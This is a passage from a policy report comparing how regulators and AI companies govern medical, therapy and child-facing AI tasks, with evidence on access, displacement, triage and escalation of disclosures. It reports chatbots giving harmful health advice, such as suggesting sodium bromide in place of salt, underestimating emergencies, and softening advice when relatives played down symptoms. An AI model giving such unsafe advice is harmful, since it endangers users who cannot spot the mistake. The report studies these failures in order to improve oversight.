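3. For those people, a regulator should compare the AI with nothing, rather than with a good clinician who has time for them.

Care is scarce in many places. Utah, for example, estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate behavioural healthcare. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, describes strained mental health services and gaps in the support young people say they need.

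The next step in the argument is weaker, because people who can't see a professional rarely do nothing. They search the internet, ask a relative or rely on what they already know. The Oxford comparison group did much the same, and they were better than people using 2024 chatbots at naming the condition and no worse at deciding what to do. For medical questions, then, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and a search engine.

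Therapy may be different, since a search engine can't offer a conversation. The Therabot trial compared a chatbot with a waiting list, which is close to the comparison needed to test the access argument, and the chatbot did well. But staff monitored the conversations, so the result doesn't extend to unmonitored chatbots.

The argument also depends on how many users would otherwise have seen a professional. As an invented example, suppose everyone who needs help uses an AI service instead of anything else, that it gives them 60 percent of the benefit a professional would, and that alternatives like a search engine give none. If 30 percent would otherwise have seen a professional, the average benefit doubles, from 30 to 60 percent of what it would be if everyone saw one. If 80 percent would have, it falls from 80 to 60 percent. In this simple case, the AI does good on balance when the percentage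 of a professional's benefit it provides is higher than the percentage of users who would have seen a professional.

An AI service could improve the average outcome and still do a lot of harm if the people who give up their therapist for it are the most seriously ill.

### When AI replaces a person

Teenagers give entertainment and curiosity, rather than a scarcity of help, as their main reasons for using AI companions. In figures from Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 30 percent mentioned entertainment, 28 percent curiosity, 18 percent advice, 17 percent that the companion is always available, and 14 percent that it doesn't judge them. These are reasons for using companions, not for seeking treatment, but they suggest that many teenagers would use a chatbot even if a counsellor were free.

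Some of Hopelab's interviewees turned to AI before turning to people, and others turned to it instead. A girl who rehearses with a chatbot what she will tell her mother may get help sooner, but if she feels better after the chat and tells nobody, she may not get help at all. *More youths report using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 63.3 percent of respondents hadn't discussed with anyone their use of chatbots for mental health advice. An adult who might have arranged proper care often won't know that a young person may need it.

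The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who mostly used it for things other than company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

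In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent of them, so even a chatbot that isn't used for companionship may leave its users with less company. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how lonely they said they felt. The study was about friends and colleagues, and it doesn't show that anyone gave up a therapist.

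Research from before chatbots were widely used hints that online information may replace some professional care. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in internet searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same problem. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, such as visits for a cold that would pass on its own. Others may have been needed, and the number of visits doesn't show how many.

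A health service could measure displacement directly by offering a tested chatbot to a random half of the people on a waiting list, then comparing how many in each half came to their appointment and how ill they were by then.

AI is least likely to displace human help among people who have nobody to turn to. In the Gallup survey, young people with none of the kinds of friendship it asked about were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family. For a 16-year-old in that position, the alternative to AI may be little or no help. She also has the fewest people around to notice if the chatbot gives her bad advice.

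### When the user can't see the mistake

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet after reading that table salt was bad for him. He followed its advice, replaced his salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. But a pharmacist would probably have stopped him, and the answer included no warning that he needed to ask one.

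Bad answers are common enough that users can't ignore the risk. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that when researchers put medical questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". The Oxford participants were ordinary adults, and they could barely tell the chatbots' right suggestions from the wrong ones. A child, or someone who is confused or in great distress, would probably find this even harder.

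A vulnerable person may also depend on someone else to describe her symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports on a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which some cases included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the service much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care. Doctors face the same pressure, for example when a daughter insists that her mother is only tired, but they can see the patient for themselves.

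### When help is urgent

The same test produced the headline that ChatGPT Health had underestimated 51.6 percent of emergencies. The figure came from four cases, two of severe asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 versions. The service had to answer with one of four letters and couldn't ask questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of those four cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the emergency 17 percent of the time. When they could answer in their own words, this rose to 50 percent, but every one of those answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day category, so this advice counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told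 the patient to go to hospital if a further check showed something worrying.

The headline therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the concern is real, because a severe asthma attack can kill within hours and "today" may be too late. In another test, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a general model given Japanese descriptions of symptoms repeatedly failed to treat urgent warning signs as urgent.

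Whether this delays care depends again on what people would otherwise have done. In the Oxford study, people with a chatbot underestimated urgency, but so did people without one. A purpose-built tool may even speed up care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues, who looked at both what patients intended to do and the care they then received. After using an AI symptom checker, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

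These results favour letting people use a symptom checker that interviews them and that its maker has tested on real patients. They give much weaker support for relying on a general chatbot in an emergency. The access argument hardly applies in an emergency, because an ambulance call handler doesn't have a waiting list of several months, as a therapist does. A chatbot that suspects an emergency should give the number to call before it asks anything else.

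## Do the frameworks agree when given the same tasks?

Few regulators would object to a chatbot telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. They agree much less about everyday tasks, such as interviewing a patient before an appointment or renewing a prescription, partly because they judge these tasks by different features.

### Eight features that decide the answer

| Feature | What a regulator wants to know | Rules that depend on it |
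|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm could a mistake do? | The international regulators' risk table, the EU's Rule 11 |
| Reversibility | Could someone undo the harm? | Utah's rule for choosing pilots |
| Time pressure | Is there time to check the output? | The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions |
| Detection | Could the person who receives the output spot a mistake? | The US exemption for clinicians' software |
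| Rules or judgement | Do written rules settle the answer? | Utah's acne pilot, the EU exemption for narrow procedural tasks |
| Relationship | Does the benefit or the danger come from a bond? | Illinois on therapy, New York and California on children |
| Legal effect | Does the output change someone's rights, or does the law reserve the act for licensed people? | Prescribing law, Anthropic's rule on benefits decisions |
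| Age or condition | Is this person easier to harm than most? | Child-safety laws, the exclusions in Utah's pilots |

No framework uses all eight features, and most depend mainly on two or three. The features also affect each other. For example, reversibility helps little without detection, because a doctor can cancel a mistaken renewal only if someone notices it.

Utah relies on written rules when it lets AI make a first treatment decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will consider further such pilots only if fixed rules limit the AI to low-risk care that follows clinical guidelines. Fixed rules make mistakes easier to find because a reviewer can compare each decision with them.

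Legal effect matters most in European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* applies that right to medicine and distinguishes software that makes suggestions from software that decides by itself but asks for human input in some cases. A renewal service that escalates only its difficult cases would be in the second, partly automated group, and its other patients would get a decision that no person had made.

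### How researchers sort the same tasks

Academics have proposed many scales for dividing work between people and AI. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) contains one of the earliest to cover everyday tasks. Lubars and Tan suggested that people decide whether to delegate a task based on their motivation to do it, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. They collected 992 usable survey responses from Americans, each about one of 100 tasks. Respondents chose how much of the task to delegate on a four-point scale, from 1 (a person does it alone) to 4 (the AI does it alone).

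None of the 100 tasks reached an average score of 3.5, the threshold for preferring full automation. Scheduling an important business meeting scored 3.0. Diagnosing depression scored 2.2, planning its treatment 2.0, and explaining the diagnosis and options to the patient 1.6.

Most frameworks would put these tasks in a similar order, but for different reasons. Regulators usually start from possible harm. In the survey, people were more willing to delegate an expert's task if they trusted the machine's ability (a correlation of 0.59), and less willing if the task needed social skills (−0.29). The correlations with risk were not statistically significant. Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey, they often disagreed, and ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the scores are a rough guide to what people wanted then.

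In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about their own tasks. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where AI handles a task alone, to H5, where it needs continuous human involvement. In 45.2 percent of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted H3, an equal partnership. They were positive about automating 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks, usually because it would free up time for more valuable work.

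The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what AI could do, but they didn't ask the people the workers serve. A social worker might reasonably want AI to write her case notes because it would save her the typing. A mistake would probably harm the family in those notes more than it would harm her, and the family might choose a different level.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by whether the user operates the AI, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions or only observes. They point out that a developer can choose a low level even for a very capable system. But they treat whoever makes the request as the user, so a doctor who approves an AI's treatment plan and a frightened patient who clicks "accept" on the same plan would both be approvers, although only the doctor is likely to spot a mistake. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency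 in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting medical AI according to whether it deals with the clinician, the patient, the two together, or other parts of the health system.

Other schemes for medicine mostly count how much the software does before a person steps in. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use to describe and bill for their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, has three levels for software that draws its own clinical conclusions:

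- At Level I, a doctor must accept or reject the software's recommendation.
- At Level II, the software will act unless someone uses a reasonable opportunity to stop it first.
- At Level III, it acts immediately and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

Utah's renewal pilots start at about the AMA's Level I and later move to something like Level III. Allegheny County's tool isn't medical, but its highest scores work much like Level II, because an investigation follows unless a supervisor overrules the score. The AMA's levels are more informative than a rule that only requires a human to be able to intervene, because they show what happens if that person does nothing.

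Even so, a level doesn't show how well anyone checks the AI's work. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a liability proposal focused on children's medicine, calls oversight meaningful only if the reviewer is competent, has enough time and information, and doesn't routinely approve everything. *When Doctors and AI Interact* discusses a five-level scale on which responsibility could move from the doctor to the software's designer as automation increases. It questions whether this would work, because so many people shape an algorithm that its "autonomy" is hard to define.

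*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of AI in psychotherapy, borrowed from self-driving cars. Assistive AI does small, concrete tasks, some of them directly with patients, such as collecting information from them and teaching them basic facts about their condition. Collaborative AI produces much of the therapy's content for a therapist to check, or runs a chat while the therapist monitors it. Autonomous AI conducts the whole treatment.

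In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison with cars, because therapy depends far more on personal context and its results are harder to measure. Their own five levels describe how long an AI stays coherent, from one session to a whole course of treatment. They argue that even an AI that could carry out every part of therapy might not help patients as much as a therapist does. This matters for regulators, who could easily mistake a technical level for evidence that patients get better.

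### Eight tasks under six frameworks

The verdicts in the next table are an interpretation of the texts, not rulings by a court or regulator. They use these terms:

- Direct: the AI may do the task without a professional's approval.
- Direct with conditions: it may do so if the product meets certain requirements.
- Through a professional: a professional must decide what takes effect.
- Forbidden: the AI may not do the task, even if a professional approves its output.
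- Not covered: the framework has no specific rule for the task, though another law may have one.

Patients are adults unless the table says otherwise. The history is for a first appointment with a psychologist, and the drug for the 15-year-old is an antidepressant. The child who mentions self-harm is using a general chatbot, except under the English guidance, where the child is using a school's AI tutor. New York's law applies from January 2027.

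| Task | FDA device rules | Illinois therapy law | Utah's AI pilots | New York's law on minors | English guidance for schools and social care | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a visit | Not covered | Direct | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft therapy notes | Not covered | Through a professional | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
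| Take a history before an appointment | Direct with conditions | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Direct with conditions |
| Renew a stable adult's antidepressant | Direct with conditions | Through a professional | Direct with conditions | Not covered | Not covered | Through a professional |
| Start a drug for a 15-year-old | Direct with conditions | Through a professional | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Through a professional |
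| Tutor algebra | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Direct with conditions | Direct with conditions | Direct with conditions |
| Answer a child who mentions self-harm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Direct with conditions | Direct with conditions | Direct with conditions |
| Score a child-abuse referral | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Through a professional | Not covered |

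For both prescriptions, the FDA mainly requires the software to be an authorised device, and separate laws on who may prescribe would still apply. The Illinois verdicts on drugs concern advanced practice psychiatric nurses because the Act covers them but not physicians. Utah's pilots exclude the 15-year-old, but an ordinary doctor in Utah could still use AI to help decide what to prescribe.

Of the 48 verdicts, 28 are "not covered". The frameworks rarely contradict each other, mainly because they rarely cover the same task.

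### The sharpest conflicts

Stade and colleagues judge a task by how concrete it is. Their example of the lowest-risk stage is an AI that asks a patient with insomnia how she slept each night last week, so that the therapist can start the session sooner. A psychologist who used it in Illinois would probably break the law, because Illinois judges the task by who is talking to the client. The state bars AI from therapeutic communication, which includes direct interaction with a client to understand her "thoughts, emotions, or experiences".

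Illinois's rule is more convincing for an open-ended interview about trauma than for a sleep diary, where it is too broad because a paper form could lawfully ask the same questions. The state could let AI ask questions that the therapist has chosen, as long as she reads the answers before the session and the AI escalates any sign of danger.

A state's rules and an AI supplier's policy can conflict over renewing an antidepressant. Suppose a company built its renewal service on Claude. After Utah's first phase, the state could let prescriptions go out before a doctor read them, but Anthropic's policy wouldn't. The company could switch to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't specify when the review must happen. Whether a doctor reads a prescription before it goes out might then depend on which model the company had bought, and patients would have no reason to know that.

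England expects a school's AI tutor to notice signs of distress, while Illinois forbids licensed professionals, including social workers, to let AI detect emotions or mental states. A licensed social worker at a Chicago school who used such a tutor might therefore break the law if the state considered its use part of a therapy service. Illinois may have good reasons to distrust software that guesses feelings from a face, but they don't justify ignoring a pupil who has typed that she wants to die.

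Even where frameworks agree on a task, they can set incompatible conditions. The English standards expect an AI tutor to notice if a pupil often talks about her family, so it has to use what she said in earlier sessions. New York's law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars that use. The Business Council objected that an early version of the bill would cover tutoring and homework tools in schools and libraries. The final version's exemption for single-purpose tools probably doesn't cover a tutor that can answer a pupil in distress.

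### Where no rule applies

Scoring a child-abuse referral may have the most serious consequences of any task in the table, yet almost no rules address it specifically. Only England's non-statutory guidance seems to cover it, through a general principle of professional oversight. Most of the frameworks protect people who use a product or receive a service, such as patients, pupils and customers, but a family under investigation never chose the software and may not know it exists.

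The other large disagreement is over clinical notes. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts automated charting near the bottom of its scale and calls the risk very low. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records without oversight, the "terrible mistakes" would severely affect some lives, given enough patients. Both can be right, because a single note rarely hurts anyone, but a large health service produces millions of them.

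Adults who are vulnerable for reasons other than age also get little specific protection. Outside states with crisis-referral rules, such as California and New York, the man in sudden crisis depends mostly on his chatbot company's own rules.

### Exclude, protect or refer?

The frameworks handle the 15-year-old's vulnerability in three ways. Utah excludes her from the acne pilot. New York lets her use chatbots but restricts what the chatbots may do. Illinois and Anthropic let AI help with her prescription if a professional approves it.

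Excluding the child from the service protects her from the AI's mistakes but gives her nothing in its place. Safeguards let her keep using it, but only if the company knows she is a child. Requiring a professional makes the most sense when she starts an antidepressant, because her age is known in advance, the decision can usually wait for a doctor, and a mistake could be serious. This requirement would help less if no doctor could see her for months.

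The choice is harder when vulnerability appears halfway through a conversation. Suppose the man in crisis first asks a chatbot about trouble sleeping, then twenty minutes later writes that his family would be better off without him. A screening questionnaire at the start would have let him through, and safeguards for under-18s don't apply to him. If the law had reserved the whole conversation for a professional, he might have been on a waiting list or using a general chatbot the law didn't cover.

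He needs an AI that checks every user for signs of danger, and a person who takes over when it finds them. Excluding him at that point is safe only if the service connects him to someone. Utah's pilots partly meet this need, since patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any hour. But a man in danger may not ask, so the AI should offer to connect him, give him a crisis number and stay in the conversation until someone answers.

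For the woman with dementia, the change may take months. She might answer every question sensibly on any given day but contradict what she said in spring. A service that starts afresh each time would miss this, so the service needs to compare her answers over time and involve a clinician when they stop making sense.

### When a reminder call becomes a disclosure

Task-based rules depend on a task staying the same once it has started. Suppose an AI phones the woman with dementia to remind her of Thursday's appointment. She says she can't come because her nephew, who looks after her, locks the door when he goes out. An administrative call has become a possible disclosure of abuse.

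Illinois law works badly here if her appointment is with a psychologist. The Act defines administrative support as tasks that "do not involve communication", but gives appointment reminders as an example. Once she is upset, any reassurance from the AI could count as therapeutic communication, so a cautious company might program it to repeat the appointment time and hang up.

The same thing can happen with almost any task in the table that involves talking to someone. A pupil working on an equation may say she is afraid to go home, and a patient renewing a prescription may mention she has stopped eating. Regulators who permit a task because it is harmless have considered only the conversation they expected.

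Defenders of task rules can reply that people already manage this. A good clinic teaches its receptionist, who isn't a therapist, to recognise a disclosure and tell the right colleague. Escalation rules do the same for AI. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes AI that runs a clinical process from the scan to the follow-up appointment, and even at the highest level of autonomy, the AI escalates exceptions to a human.

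This reply works if the AI can recognise most disclosures without overwhelming the staff. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 reminder calls and 100 patients disclose abuse. It recognises 90 percent of the disclosures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other calls. Staff get 1,089 alerts, of which 90, about one in twelve, are real. Checking the alerts at five minutes each would take about 91 hours, while listening to every call at two minutes each would take more than 3,300. Escalation is practical in this example, though the AI would still miss ten disclosures.

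The alert also has to reach someone who can act on it, and that can't be the nephew, even if he is her emergency contact. If he reads her messages, the AI shouldn't text her about what she said. Until a person takes over, the AI needs to be able to say something kind and ask whether she is safe, so lawmakers should exempt such replies from any ban on therapeutic communication.

Companies may not want many escalations, because each one takes staff time. Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, and that companies must treat an escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly. Other regulators should do the same.

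Escalation works least well when the signs are faint. If the woman says only that her nephew doesn't like her going out, she hasn't said anything that would obviously trigger it. A receptionist who has known her for ten years might hear that something is wrong, but a clinic that automates every call loses that chance. The clinic could preserve some of that chance by having a person make every third or fourth call to patients with dementia.

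### Judging results or whole products instead

Some critics of task lists would rather judge AI by its results. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that developers ask what evidence would justify the next level of action and which errors are disproportionately dangerous, instead of whether a system is intelligent enough. A regulator could then let AI do any task once patients did well enough with it.

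This would avoid some arbitrary results. Illinois could permit the sleep diary if trials showed that it helped patients and did no harm. It would also catch problems that no task list mentions, such as patients who stop seeing their doctor because renewals have become easy.

But someone must decide what to allow before there are any results. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that research was still concentrated on benchmarks and controlled tests. Rare harms are also hard to detect from results. A regulator can find out within a term whether pupils are learning algebra, but a clinic might make thousands of reminder calls before one patient disclosed abuse. Good average results could also hide bad ones for a small group, such as people with dementia. Measured outcomes are therefore a good basis for relaxing a rule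 on a common task, but a poor one for deciding which rules to start with.

The other proposal is to approve whole products. A regulator would assess the reminder service against everything patients might say to it, so the company couldn't avoid responsibility by saying it had only sold a scheduling tool. England's school standards work roughly like this, since the supplier of an algebra tutor must also plan for a pupil who mentions self-harm.

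Judging a product as a whole works well when it has one main use. But a general assistant may tutor algebra, discuss a blood test and comfort a widower, and no single judgment would suit all three. A strict rule for the whole product can also restrict harmless uses, as California's daily time limit does with homework. The FDA already divides products for this reason. It has a separate policy for assessing the device functions of a product that also has exempt functions.

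Regulators could keep rules based on tasks and also test how products respond when the task changes. Before a clinic bought the reminder service, it could have actors take a few hundred calls. Some would confirm the appointment, some would disclose abuse plainly, and some would hint at it while someone playing a relative listened in the background. The clinic would learn how many disclosures the AI recognised, what it said next and how long a person took to respond.
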